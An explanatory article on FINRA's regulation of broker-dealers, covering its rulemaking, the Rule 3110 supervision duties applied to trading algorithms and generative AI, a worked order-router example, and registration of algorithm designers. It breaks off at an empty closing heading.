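# FINRA's supervision rules for trading algorithms and generative AI

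## FINRA, its member firms and the force of its rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit body that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. It examines these firms, writes rules for them, registers their staff, and disciplines firms and individuals who break its rules or the federal securities laws. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. Brokerage firms have long used algorithms to place orders, and many now also use generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to prompts. FINRA has no separate rulebook for such systems. It holds firms and certain people within them responsible for what the software does, mostly under rules it wrote with human employees in mind.

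### A private regulator that brokers have to join

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body with legal power to make and enforce rules for its members under a government agency's oversight. Stock exchanges and clearing agencies are also self-regulatory organizations. The SEC (2008) has described self-regulation under SEC oversight as "a basic premise" of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal statute on securities trading. FINRA's legal form, the registered securities association, dates from the U.S. Congress' *Maloney Act* (1938). The National Association of Securities Dealers was formed in 1939, and in 2007 it combined with the member-regulation arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA, according to FINRA's *The “What to Expect” Webcast Series*.

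A broker that serves the public cannot in practice leave FINRA and stay in business, even though FINRA is a self-regulatory organization. Section 15 of the Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, requires brokers, which trade securities for other people, and dealers, which trade for their own accounts, to register with the SEC. It also bars a registered broker or dealer from carrying out or soliciting securities trades unless it belongs to a registered securities association or trades solely on a national exchange of which it is a member. FINRA is the only such association open to general securities firms, and the single-exchange exception is of little use to a broker whose customers' orders go to several trading venues. The membership requirement does not cover trades in certain short-term debt, such as commercial paper, and the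 SEC can exempt firms by rule or order.

The U.S. Code also sets conditions that FINRA must meet as a registered securities association. FINRA's rules must leave membership open to any registered broker or dealer, subject to exceptions such as a disqualifying record, and FINRA must turn away anyone who is not a registered broker or dealer. Its rules must also give members fair representation in choosing directors, and at least one director must represent issuers and investors and have no tie to a broker or dealer. FINRA's Board of Governors has 23 industry and public members.

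The SEC has broad formal power over FINRA. Under section 19 of the Exchange Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, FINRA cannot put a rule change into effect unless the SEC approves it or the statute otherwise permits it. The SEC can add to, delete or rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, after giving notice and a chance for interested persons to comment. It also reviews FINRA's disciplinary sanctions. If FINRA fails to enforce the law or its own rules without reasonable justification, the SEC can censure it, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it.

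Under the U.S. Code, the SEC can also act against a broker directly on several grounds, including failing "reasonably to supervise" another person who then violates the securities laws. The supervisor has a defense if there were procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have carried out their duties under that system, with no reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring it. As worded, this provision covers only the supervision of persons, which matters when software does part of the work. FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, is broader and covers the firm's business as well as its people.

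### Member firms and their people

*Article I Definitions* of FINRA's By-Laws defines a *member firm* as any broker or dealer that FINRA has admitted to membership. FINRA classifies firms by their number of registered people. A small firm has up to 150, a mid-size firm has 151 to 499, and a large firm has 500 or more. A trading firm with 100 registered people is therefore small, no matter how many orders its computers send.

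An *associated person* is, with one exception, a human being who fits at least one of these descriptions:

- someone who has registered with FINRA or applied to do so;
- a sole proprietor, partner, officer, director or branch manager of a member firm, or a natural person in a similar role;
- a natural person in the securities business who controls the firm or whom the firm controls, directly or indirectly, whether or not that person has to register.

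For Rule 8210 alone, which lets FINRA demand information and testimony, FINRA also counts any other person listed on a particular schedule of the firm's registration form. That person can be a company that owns part of the firm.

Many associated persons must register. The wording of Rule 1210 that FINRA proposed to the SEC requires each person engaged in a member's securities business to register as a representative or a principal, in every category that fits their work, unless an exemption applies. A person registered in one category may not act in another unless the rules allow it. A *registered representative* carries out the securities business, for instance by selling securities to customers or trading them, and a *registered principal* manages or supervises that business.

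FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* defines a principal as someone actively engaged in managing the firm's securities business, including supervision and staff training. The chief executive and chief financial officer are automatically principals, as is any other associated person who performs a function that FINRA's rules reserve for a principal. Principals register in specific categories, so someone who supervises securities trading must register as a Securities Trader Principal. This requires passing the General Securities Principal examination and registering as a Securities Trader beforehand or at the same time. FINRA allows a representative with at least 18 months' experience in the previous five years to act as a principal for 120 days before passing the examination. Most firms need at least two registered principals, according to CertFuel's *Associated Persons and the Registration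 Framework*, a guide for examination candidates.

These definitions exclude software. A principal must be a person associated with a member, and, apart from the Rule 8210 exception, an associated person must be a natural person. A firm therefore cannot register a program as its trader or appoint one as its supervising principal, and FINRA cannot fine or bar a program. If an algorithm floods a market with faulty orders, FINRA can pursue the firm and those of its people who were responsible for the algorithm or for supervising its use. The firm is responsible even for an algorithm it bought from a vendor. The vendor will usually be neither a member nor an associated person, so FINRA cannot discipline it.

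### How a proposal becomes a binding rule

An idea for a rule can come from FINRA staff, member firms, investors, the SEC or one of FINRA's committees. According to FINRA, staff research the idea, assess its economic impact and usually take it to advisory committees. The committees for small and large firms both review a proposal before it goes to the Board. The Board can then authorize a regulatory notice asking for public comment, typically for one to two months, or send the proposal straight to the SEC. *How an Idea Becomes a Rule* (Adams, 2025), an outline from FINRA's general counsel's office, describes a full process with two rounds of comment, the first on FINRA's notice and the second on the SEC filing.

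Once FINRA files a proposal, the SEC publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and generally takes comments for 21 days. FINRA usually has to respond to the comments. If it changes the proposal substantially because of them, staff go back to the Board.

Under the U.S. Code, the SEC has 45 days from the publication of a proposed rule change to approve it, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. The SEC can extend this period by up to 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, and it can extend that deadline by up to 60 days, for a maximum of 240. If the SEC misses the applicable deadline, the statute treats the change as approved. The SEC must judge whether the change is consistent with the Exchange Act and, if it is, approve it, even if SEC staff would have drafted the rule differently.

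FINRA can file rule changes for immediate effect if they concern fees, administrative matters or interpretations of its existing rules. The SEC can suspend these changes within 60 days of filing.

Rule 3290 illustrates the pace of FINRA's rulemaking. In 2025 FINRA published a notice seeking comment on the rule, which would replace two older rules on what brokers' staff do outside their firms. In an April 2026 progress report, FINRA (2026) wrote that it had revised the proposal in response to the feedback before filing it, and that the SEC had by then received more than 2,000 comments. The SEC approved the rule on September 15, 2026. When FINRA published its quarterly policy agenda on October 12, after more than a year of work on the rule, it had not yet announced when firms must comply, so the rule did not yet bind them.

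### Examination, settlement and sanctions

FINRA checks compliance through routine examinations, market surveillance and investigations. In its April report, FINRA described moving certain lower-risk firms from a four-year to a six-year examination cycle and monitoring them in between to identify any that need an earlier examination. AI products can change a lot in six years, so much of the oversight of these firms' AI use depends on that monitoring.

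If an investigation suggests a violation, FINRA now meets the firm or individual at the end of its fact-finding to share what it has found. It then allows 30 days for a "Wells response", a written argument against bringing charges. Many cases end in a settlement, usually a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, in which the firm or individual accepts findings and a sanction without a hearing. Contested cases go to a hearing panel.

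The U.S. Code requires FINRA to have sanctions available that range from censure and fines, through limits on a firm's activities, to suspension and expulsion. FINRA can also suspend or bar an individual from associating with any member firm. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm generally cannot do business with the public, and a barred person cannot work for any firm that can. FINRA must report each final sanction to the SEC, and the firm or individual then has 30 days to ask for a review. FINRA's Rule 9370 puts every sanction except a bar or an expulsion on hold while the SEC considers the request, though the statute itself does not put any sanction on hold. The SEC can uphold the sanction, reduce it or set it aside.

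### Which documents bind a firm

FINRA publishes far more than rules, and much of what it has written about AI is not in a rule at all. The legal line between rules and guidance comes from SEC Rule 19b-4, here as it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Suppose FINRA makes a statement generally available to its members, and the statement sets or changes a standard, limit or guideline on their obligations or on the meaning of an existing rule. The SEC treats that statement as a proposed rule change, which FINRA must file, unless an existing rule "reasonably and fairly" implies it. (Purely administrative matters are also exempt.)

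FINRA cannot lawfully create a new duty just by publishing a notice. Ignoring guidance is not itself a violation, but a firm that does so may well have violated the underlying rule, and the guidance is good evidence of how FINRA will read that rule when it brings a case. A narrow reporting requirement leaves FINRA little room for interpretation, while a general duty to supervise reasonably can require a great deal of firms using a technology that nobody had in mind when FINRA drafted the rule.

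| Document | Where it comes from | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | The SEC adopts it under a federal statute | Binds firms; both the SEC and FINRA can enforce it |
| FINRA rule | FINRA's Board authorizes it; the SEC approves it or lets it take effect | Binds member firms and associated persons |
| Supplementary material | Numbered paragraphs attached to a FINRA rule, with the same route through the SEC | Same force as the rule |
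| Regulatory notice | FINRA publishes it to announce a rule, request comment or give guidance | An announced rule binds because of the SEC's approval; guidance explains existing duties; a request for comment binds nobody |
| FAQ | FINRA answers a specific question about a rule | Guidance on a narrow point |
| Annual oversight report | FINRA describes findings from its oversight and practices it has seen at firms | No new duty; a guide to what examiners may look for |
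| Blog post | FINRA staff explain a policy or a plan | No new duty; the least formal of the seven |

Supplementary material has more legal weight than its name suggests. It is marked by the number after the decimal point in a citation such as Rule 4515.01, and FINRA's October agenda lists an amendment to that paragraph among its SEC rule filings. Legal force drops sharply from supplementary material to notices. The order of the last four rows reflects formality and custom, since no statute ranks a FAQ above an oversight report.

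The main texts on automated systems fall on both sides of that break:

- **2015:** FINRA publishes guidance on supervising trading algorithms and proposes that the people who design them register.
- **January 2017:** The registration requirement takes effect, as a FINRA rule with SEC approval.
- **June 2024:** FINRA issues a regulatory notice on generative AI, which is guidance.
- **December 2025:** FINRA publishes its first official text on AI agents, systems that plan and take actions on a user's behalf, in its annual oversight report for 2026.
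- **October 2026:** After a roundtable in September, FINRA is still gathering views for draft guidance on the use of AI tools under its rules. Its agenda gives the timetable as the fourth quarter of 2026 "and following", and includes no proposal for a new rule on AI.

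## The duty to supervise under Rule 3110

Most of what FINRA expects from firms that use algorithms or AI comes from Rule 3110, its general supervision rule. The rule's text, *3110. Supervision*, requires each member firm to run a system for supervising its people, and to have written procedures for supervising both its people and its business. It contains no provision on algorithms or AI. The rule took effect in December 2014 and replaced older rules of the National Association of Securities Dealers and the New York Stock Exchange, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) explained.

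### The supervisory system

A firm must have a system for supervising the activities of every associated person that is "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision, whichever employee it puts in charge.

The firm must designate at least one suitably registered principal for each type of securities business it conducts. A firm that trades shares for customers and also underwrites bonds needs a principal with authority over each activity, though the rule does not stop one person from covering both if they hold the right registrations. The firm must also assign each registered person to a supervisor. A share trader's work therefore comes under both the principal for share trading and the trader's assigned supervisor, who may well be the same person.

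This part of the rule requires a firm to assign a supervisor to each registered person, but not to unregistered people. An unregistered programmer who maintains trading software can still be an associated person, in which case the firm must supervise the programmer's work.

Supervisors need the experience or training to do the job, and the firm must make reasonable efforts to check that they have it. The rule does not specify how well a principal must understand trading software to supervise the desk that uses it. Every registered person must also attend a compliance meeting or interview at least once a year. A recorded webcast is acceptable if the firm can verify that each person watched all of it and gives them a way to ask questions.

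### What the written procedures must contain

A firm's *written supervisory procedures* set out who supervises what, how and how often they do it, and how they record it. They must give each supervisor's title, registration status, location and responsibilities. The firm also keeps a record, for at least three years, of supervisors' names and the dates they held the role, so FINRA can find out who supervised a trading desk on a given day in that period.

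A firm must enforce its written procedures, so a good manual that nobody follows is a violation. It must promptly amend the procedures when the law or its own supervisory system changes, and tell the affected staff. FINRA lets firms restrict access to the detailed settings of their monitoring, such as the criteria for flagging trades for review, to supervisors, because traders who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it.

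The procedures must provide for several kinds of review:

- **Transactions.** A registered principal reviews all transactions relating to the firm's investment banking or securities business, and the review must be "evidenced in writing".
- **Correspondence.** The firm reviews letters, emails and other written messages to and from outsiders, looking for complaints, customers' instructions, money or securities, and subjects that need review under other rules. It also checks internal messages for those subjects. (Rule 2210 deals separately with approval of material for the public.)
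- **Complaints.** The firm must record, acknowledge and respond to every written complaint. FINRA left oral complaints out of this requirement because they are hard to capture, but warned that ignoring one could breach its general conduct rule, Rule 2010.
- **Suspicious trades.** The firm looks for possible insider trading and market manipulation in its own accounts, in accounts of its staff and in certain accounts of their relatives. If it finds a trade that may have broken the rules, it must promptly investigate.

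Firms with an investment banking business have to report these internal investigations to FINRA every quarter. They must also report a confirmed violation within five business days of finishing the investigation.

The procedures must prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to anyone they supervise, or having such a person decide their pay or continued employment. A head of trading who personally runs a trading strategy therefore needs somebody else to supervise it. Firms that cannot arrange this, such as a firm with one employee, can use an exception if they document why compliance is impossible and how their arrangement still amounts to reasonable supervision. They do not have to notify FINRA that they are using the exception.

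The rule also covers subtler conflicts. For example, a supervisor may hesitate to challenge a trader who brings in a large share of the firm's revenue. The firm does not have to eliminate every conflict, but its procedures must be reasonably designed to prevent conflicts from undermining supervision.

### Inspections

Firms must review each of their businesses at least once a year and inspect their offices on a schedule that depends on what each office does. An *office of supervisory jurisdiction* performs certain functions, such as executing orders, approving new accounts or supervising other branches. Firms must inspect these offices every year, along with any branch that supervises smaller locations. They must inspect other branches at least every three years. Locations that do not count as branches, such as some home offices, must be inspected on a regular schedule, which FINRA presumes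 will be at least every three years.

The inspector generally cannot work at the office under inspection or report to anyone who does. Staff from a separate compliance department can conduct the inspection. The firm keeps a written report of each inspection for at least three years.

FINRA is revising this part of the rule. FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* describes one proposal to make a pilot program for remote inspections permanent, and another to lengthen the presumed inspection cycle for non-branch locations and simplify the treatment of home offices. FINRA's account of the meeting (2026) lists the remote-inspection proposal among those the Board approved for filing with the SEC. In October, FINRA still planned to file it by the end of the year. These changes concern where people work and how firms inspect those places. The annual review of the business is a more useful check on a trading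 program, because a program has no office to inspect.

### What counts as reasonable

Rule 3110 does not make a firm liable for every violation by its staff. In the 2014 notice, FINRA wrote that the standard "recognizes that a supervisory system cannot guarantee firm-wide compliance". It also repeated its 1999 guidance that a reasonable system is "a product of sound thinking and within the bounds of common sense" and accounts for the particular features of the firm's business.

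The supplementary material lists factors that procedures must take into account, including the firm's size and structure, the complexity of its products, its volume of business and the disciplinary history of its people. For example, a daily review of the trade list by one principal might be adequate at a firm that handles forty orders a day, but it would be close to useless at a firm whose software sends four million.

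The list also includes "red flags", meaning signs of irregularities or misconduct, which change what supervision is reasonable. For example, checking a sample of each trader's orders every month may be sensible until one trader's cancellations suddenly rise tenfold. If the supervisor sees the increase and carries on as before, the firm will find it hard to defend its supervision, even if the trader turns out to have an innocent explanation.

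FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, made a similar point in a 2026 speech about staff who discuss business on messaging services that their firm does not monitor. According to Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On ‘FINRA Forward’* (2026), he acknowledged that even a robust compliance program may not prevent every breach by an individual, but said FINRA would continue to bring cases where it had evidence of underlying misconduct or a genuine breakdown in supervision. He also said the industry would benefit from clearer expectations, for instance on whether FINRA expects a firm to copy the contents of an employee's device without specific red flags.

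That last point is a weakness of the standard. A firm may learn that its design was unreasonable only when FINRA examines it, possibly after something has gone wrong. Hindsight could then bias the judgment, because a warning that looked like one of several hundred routine alerts in March can look unmistakable after a failure in April.

### Failure to supervise under the Exchange Act

The SEC enforces the Exchange Act's own provision on failure to supervise, which dates from 1964. According to a 1992 SEC speech, the agency had asked Congress in 1963 for power to impose milder sanctions than suspension or revocation and to bring administrative proceedings against individuals who worked at brokerage firms.

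The U.S. Code applies the provision to individual supervisors as well as to firms, and the sanctions for an individual range from censure to a bar from the industry. In either case, the SEC must establish a violation by someone "subject to his supervision" before it can sanction the supervisor. Rule 3110 has no such condition, so a firm without procedures for its options business violates the rule even if its options traders have done nothing wrong. Rule 3110 also covers compliance with FINRA's own rules, whereas the statute covers violations of federal securities and commodities laws and the rules under them.

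The statute gives supervisors a defense if they carried out their duties under adequate procedures. A supervisor who followed an inadequate procedure exactly does not qualify. Rule 3110 has no equivalent defense, but much the same facts would help a firm show that its system was reasonable.

Not knowing about a violation does not excuse a supervisor either. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, describes an SEC case against a broker-dealer and its chief executive over an employee who allegedly gave an investment adviser inflated price quotes on mortgage-backed securities in return for a promise of business. The broker-dealer and the chief executive did not admit to knowing about the scheme, and the SEC did not need to show that they knew. It sanctioned them for lacking policies reasonably designed to prevent and detect the employee's conduct.

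It can be hard to say who counts as a supervisor. In 2009 the SEC's enforcement staff brought a case against Theodore Urban, the general counsel of a brokerage firm, alleging that he was the supervisor of an employee who broke the securities laws. An administrative law judge read the term broadly, which alarmed lawyers and compliance staff across the industry. Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer* reports that the SEC's commissioners then split evenly and dismissed the case, which left the judge's decision without effect. The commissioners did not establish a narrower definition.

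In 2022, FINRA reminded firms that chief compliance officers are not automatically supervisors under Rule 3110. Much depends on the responsibilities the firm has given them. The question of who was a supervisor also arises when software fails and several people were involved with it. An engineering manager, a head of trading and a compliance officer may all have looked at an algorithm before the firm switched it on, and clear written procedures make it much easier to tell which of them was supposed to supervise its use.

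### Delegation and evidence of review

The supplementary material to Rule 3110 allows a firm to use a *risk-based* review of transactions instead of examining each one in detail, provided the system gives it enough information to focus on the areas with the most numerous and most serious risks of violation. Firms can take a similar approach to correspondence outside the subjects they must review. If they do not review all of it before use, they must train staff in the procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures.

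The rule lets a principal delegate parts of the correspondence review to someone who is not registered, such as a junior member of the compliance team. The principal remains "ultimately responsible" and must take reasonable steps to see that the delegate does the work properly. The rule has no matching paragraph for delegating the review of transactions. The principal can use software to select trades for closer review, but must then review the software's settings and document that review.

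| Review | Can it be risk-based? | Who can do it? | What record must exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Yes | A registered principal, with automated tools if useful | Written evidence of the review, and of the principal's review of any tool's settings |
| Correspondence and internal messages | Yes, outside the mandatory subjects | A principal or a delegate; the principal stays responsible | The reviewer, the message, the date and any action on significant regulatory issues |
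| Changes to customers' account details | No, each change needs a check | A suitably qualified person, unless another rule requires a principal | A documented confirmation, notification or follow-up with the customer |
| Office inspections | Partly, within the limits on frequency | Someone independent of the office, registered or not | A written report and the date of the inspection |

Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review" of correspondence. If an email system shows that a supervisor opened 600 messages in ten minutes, that suggests the supervisor did not read them. For transactions, the rule requires written evidence of review but doesn't list what it must contain. A firm would be sensible to record the same details as it does for correspondence.

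These records also protect supervisors. A principal who investigated a suspicious pattern and reasonably concluded that it was harmless will struggle to prove it two years later without a note made at the time. But a firm can keep a complete log and still supervise poorly. Initials beside every date show only that somebody filled in the log, so an examiner has to look at what the reviewer did with the difficult entries.

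### Yearly testing and the chief executive's certificate

Two further rules require firms to check the supervisory system itself. FINRA's *3120. Supervisory Control System* requires a firm to designate, and identify to FINRA, one or more principals who must test whether its supervisory procedures are reasonably designed. These principals must amend the procedures or create new ones where the tests show a need. At least once a year, they must report to senior management on the system, the test results, any significant exceptions and the changes they made in response.

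If a firm reported gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous year, its report must also tabulate the customer complaints and internal investigations it reported to FINRA, and discuss the year's compliance work in six areas as far as they apply to the firm. One of these areas is trading and market activities, so a large electronic trading firm's report should cover the supervision of its algorithms.

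FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes* requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies and supervisory procedures. Before signing, the chief executive must have met the chief compliance officer at least once in the preceding 12 months to discuss matters that include significant compliance problems and plans for emerging areas of business. If a firm is about to introduce a new kind of trading system, they should discuss it at this meeting.

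The firm must also send a report describing the processes to the board of directors and audit committee, at their next meetings or within 45 days of the signature, whichever is earlier. If the chief executive signs the certificate after the chief compliance officer has concluded that its basis is inadequate, FINRA treats this as a violation of Rule 2010.

In signing the certificate, the chief executive does not certify that the firm complied with the law or that a particular procedure works. The accompanying report need not contain any conclusions, and signing does not by itself make the chief executive responsible for supervising a business line. The testing report under Rule 3120 is therefore the better source of evidence about a specific system, because it must disclose results and significant exceptions. The certificate is useful mainly because it makes it hard for the most senior person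 at the firm to deny any involvement in compliance. FINRA's October agenda includes a proposal to change the certificate's annual deadline.

### A worked example: an automated order router

A hypothetical mid-size firm handles 200,000 customer orders a day. It buys an *order router*, a program that decides which trading venue receives each order and whether to split it. The router bases these decisions on displayed prices, the chance of a quick trade, and fees. Some venues pay brokers for orders, so a badly configured router could earn money for the firm while giving customers worse prices.

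The firm has changed how it handles orders, and its supervision has to change too, so it must amend its written procedures. A sentence such as "the trading desk will monitor the router periodically" would not be enough. It does not say who does the monitoring, what they look for, when they do it or what record they leave. A usable version might look like this:

| Question | The firm's written procedure |
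|---|---|
| Who reviews the router? | The head of equity trading, who is a Securities Trader Principal. A deputy with the same registration covers absences. Neither of them configures the router. |
| What do they look at? | Every order that traded at a worse price than the best available quote; every order that waited more than 30 seconds; any venue whose share of orders moved by more than 10 percentage points in a week; a random sample of other orders; the router's settings; and the thresholds that produce these alerts. |
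| How often? | Alerts by the end of each trading day, the random sample weekly, and the settings every quarter and before any change. |
| How do they record it? | In a log that identifies the reviewer, the date, the orders or settings reviewed, the finding, the action and the date of any follow-up. |

Rule 3110 doesn't set these numbers. The firm chooses them and must be able to explain why they suit its business. The random sample is needed because alerts find only the kinds of problem that somebody anticipated. The threshold review guards against a threshold so loose that the router never triggers an alert.

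Supervisors may not supervise their own work, so if the head of equity trading had set the router's weights, another principal would need to review them. If the head's bonus depended on payments from trading venues, the firm would also need procedures to prevent this conflict from weakening the review. It could have someone outside the trading business check every change that increased those payments.

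Suppose an engineer changes a setting, and the share of orders going to one venue jumps from 15% to 45%. Customers start paying about half a cent more per share. On the first day, the alerts show hundreds of orders at inferior prices. The principal records the problem, has the engineer reverse the change the next morning, and asks the compliance team to work out what the firm owes its customers. The firm may have to answer for the bad prices under other rules, but the alerts and the principal's response are good evidence that its supervisory system is reasonable.

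In a worse case, the same alerts appear for three weeks, and the log entry for each of the 15 trading days is "reviewed, no issues." The router, written procedures and faulty setting are the same, but now the firm has ignored a red flag, and its records prove that the principal had the information.

The yearly test under Rule 3120 should catch this kind of weakness before a real incident does. A tester could replay old orders through the alert system with some deliberately bad routing mixed in, to see whether the alerts appear. The tester could also pick ten alerts from the past year and ask what the principal did about each. Buying the router from a vendor changes none of this, since final responsibility remains with the firm. If the vendor will not explain how the router makes its choices, the firm has to rely more heavily on checking its results. (Automatic limits that block a faulty order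 before it reaches the market come from separate requirements.)

### How the rule reaches decisions that no person made

In the example, the firm chose the router and an engineer adjusted it, but the software, rather than anyone at the firm, made the 200,000 daily choices about where to send orders. Yet the main duty in Rule 3110 is to supervise the activities of associated persons, and the router is not an associated person.

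The duty to supervise is easier to apply when an employee uses a tool to do their own work, because the firm is still supervising a person. A law-firm alert in the National Law Review considers employees who use a personal AI chatbot outside their employer's systems to prepare material for customers. The employer may be unable to see the chatbot, but it still has to supervise how the employee deals with customers. If it discovers a material problem, the alert adds, it must find out what caused the problem and how far it extends.

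The strongest argument that Rule 3110 covers the router is that the rule applies to the firm's business as well as its associated persons. FINRA's *Supervision*, an overview of the supervision rules, describes written procedures as covering both the activities of associated persons and the firm's types of business. Sending customers' orders to market is part of a broker's business whether a clerk or a program chooses the venue. A principal must review "all transactions" relating to that business, with no exception for those a machine initiated. The search for manipulative trades must also include the firm's own accounts, whoever or whatever placed the orders.

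People at the firm also selected the router, configured it, decided when to switch it on and had the chance to switch it off. A firm that fails to supervise those decisions has failed to supervise its associated persons in the ordinary sense.

FINRA published guidance specifically on supervising trading algorithms in 2015 and on generative AI in 2024. Its 2014 notice on Rule 3110 had already given some indirect support for applying the rule to trading algorithms. FINRA wrote in it that a principal who relies on software to help review trades is responsible for any deficiency in the software's criteria that makes the system unreasonable. That passage does not address software that itself needs supervision, such as the router. But it would be odd if a principal were responsible for bad settings in the program that selects trades for review, and nobody were responsible for bad settings in the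 program that made the trades. This argument by analogy from guidance carries less weight than the words "types of business" and "all transactions" in the rule itself.

Together, these provisions strongly support the view that the firm has to supervise the router. Rule 3110 requires a firm to assign each registered person a supervisor and to investigate each applicant's character, qualifications and experience before registering them, but it has no equivalent requirement to assign a supervisor to each algorithm or to investigate one before use. A firm with 80 algorithms could therefore put all of them under one principal. To challenge that arrangement, FINRA would have to argue that it was unreasonable for a business of that size.

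The Exchange Act provision fits software less well, because it requires a violation by "another person". If a trader deliberately configures a program to manipulate prices, the trader is that person and the supervisor may be liable. If the program produces an unlawful pattern of orders that nobody intended or could have foreseen, there may be no individual violator, which would make a case against an individual supervisor under the statute much harder. The SEC could still pursue the firm for any rule the firm itself broke, and FINRA could still examine the firm's supervision under Rule 3110.

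Reasonable design is also harder to judge when people cannot predict what the software will do. A principal can read the settings of a router with 20 fixed weights and ask why one changed. If the router learned its behavior from millions of past orders, the principal would learn very little from reading its internal numbers and would have to depend on tests, limits and reviews of results, all of which Rule 3110 permits. The rule does not specify how much testing is enough, or how many unexplained decisions a firm can accept before it should stop using the system.

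## Registration of the people who design trading algorithms

Since January 30, 2017, FINRA has required anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing certain trading algorithms to register as a Securities Trader. Human traders register in the same category and take the same examination. FINRA does not register the algorithms themselves.

### Who has to register

FINRA now keeps the requirement in Rule 1220(b)(4). An associated person must register as a Securities Trader if they are:

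- primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for equity, preferred or convertible debt securities; or
- responsible for supervising or directing that work from day to day.

The rule covers algorithms that trade equity securities (including options), preferred shares or convertible debt. Preferred shares rank ahead of ordinary shares for dividends, and convertible debt is a bond that the holder can exchange for shares. The rule does not cover an algorithm that trades only Treasury bonds.

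FINRA added the requirement to NASD Rule 1032(f), which it had inherited from the National Association of Securities Dealers, and moved it to Rule 1220 in October 2018. Rule 1032(f) already covered people who traded shares away from an exchange, with the firm's money or for customers. The clause on algorithms is wider because it applies whether or not the orders go to an exchange, and it covers any associated person, while the clause on trading applies only to representatives. A firm therefore cannot leave out a developer for not being a representative.

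### Which systems count as an algorithmic trading strategy

FINRA's rule defines an algorithmic trading strategy as any automated system that creates or routes orders or order-related messages, such as cancellations. A program that only cancels orders would therefore meet the definition. The only exception is a system that "solely routes orders received in their entirety to a market center".

FINRA explained the definition with examples in Regulatory Notice 16-21, *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*, which announced the rule, and in its filing with the SEC, published in the Federal Register in 2016.

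| System | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Trades an exchange-traded fund against the shares it holds when their prices diverge | Yes |
| Splits a large order into small ones so that it moves the price less | Yes |
| Sends hedging orders automatically | Yes |
| Sends each retail order, whole, to a particular market center | No |
| Breaks customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and routes those | Yes |
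| Recommends a portfolio but cannot send orders | No |
| Recommends a portfolio and sends the orders automatically through a linked router | Yes |

The order router in the earlier example is an algorithmic trading strategy because it can split orders. If the firm set the router to pass on every order whole, the exception would probably apply, but the firm would still have to supervise the router under Rule 3110.

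In the filing, FINRA also described the systems it meant as ones that generate orders or execute trades "without material intervention by any person", a phrase that is not in the rule. The phrase suggests that the requirement does not cover a program that fills in an order and waits for a trader to check and send it. But FINRA did not explain how much intervention is material, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies when a trader approves 50 orders a minute and can hardly check them.

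### Primary responsibility and significant modification

The rule does not define "primarily responsible". FINRA wrote in the notice that it did not intend to register every associated person who "touches or otherwise is involved in" an algorithm's design or development, and left each firm to work out who is primarily responsible. If one person designs the strategy, writes the code and controls later changes to it, only that person has to register.

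A new strategy may come from a committee that includes salespeople and research analysts. According to the filing in the Federal Register, the firm must then designate a suitably registered person as primarily responsible for defining what the strategy has to do, and FINRA does not treat every member of the committee as primarily responsible.

FINRA defined "significant modification" in a footnote to both documents. It is generally any change to an algorithm's code that affects the logic and functioning of its trading strategy. Changing a benchmark that the strategy uses, such as a stock index, generally counts, but switching to another supplier of market data generally does not.

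This works well when a program's behavior is written out in its code, but it is less clear when the behavior depends heavily on settings stored elsewhere. For example, a trader could double the size of a strategy's orders by editing a settings file, without touching the code. The benchmark example suggests that FINRA cares about the effect on the strategy, but the footnote refers to code. Changes to an AI model or its instructions raise the same difficulty. Smaller changes still need controls, and FINRA referred firms to its 2015 guidance on testing and approving code.

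### Why FINRA wanted designers to register

Before 2017, an employee who traded shares by hand away from an exchange had to register, but one who wrote a program to make the same trades often did not. FINRA made this comparison in *Registration of Associated Persons Who Develop Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Regulatory Notice 15-06, 2015), which first proposed requiring algorithm designers to register. FINRA was concerned that some designers did not know the securities rules well enough to build algorithms that complied with them.

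FINRA had seen algorithms send orders without checking their accuracy, flood markets with messages and run with inadequate risk controls. Some had produced wash sales, in which the same party is in effect both buyer and seller. Others had mishandled short sales, or sales of shares the seller does not own. A broker must mark such an order as short and usually has to "locate" shares to borrow before selling. A developer who doesn't know these requirements will leave out both steps, and the program will break the rules even when it works as designed.

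Registration also makes designers accountable for knowing about their firm's regulatory duties. FINRA noted in the Federal Register that, under the old rules, some designers might claim they did not have to know about them.

FINRA's stated goal was for each firm to identify and register one or more people who understand and are responsible for both the trading strategy and the code. They should know enough to judge whether the finished algorithm complies with the rules as well as whether it makes money. The rule does not quite guarantee this, because if a trader designs the strategy and a developer builds it, both must register but neither has to understand the other's work. The firm then relies on the two to communicate.

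### The examination and continuing education

Candidates must pass the Securities Industry Essentials examination, a general test, and the Series 57, which is specific to traders. FINRA's *Series 57* page lists 50 questions, 41 on trading activities and 9 on record-keeping, trade reporting, clearance and settlement. The exam is set at the level of an entry-level trader. A firm must sponsor the candidate, so a freelance developer cannot take the Series 57 independently. The first version had 125 scored questions and lasted 3 hours 45 minutes, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-45*, but FINRA has since restructured its examinations for representatives. Registered designers must also complete continuing education on regulatory developments, which FINRA required every three years in 2015 and now requires annually. In June 2026 FINRA filed a change to cut the wait before a retake from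 30 days to 15 after a first or second failure, and from 180 days to 60 after further failures within two years (FINRA, 2026). As of its October agenda, FINRA had not set a date for the shorter waits, and it planned to file changes to the continuing education program by the end of the year.

### From proposal to rule

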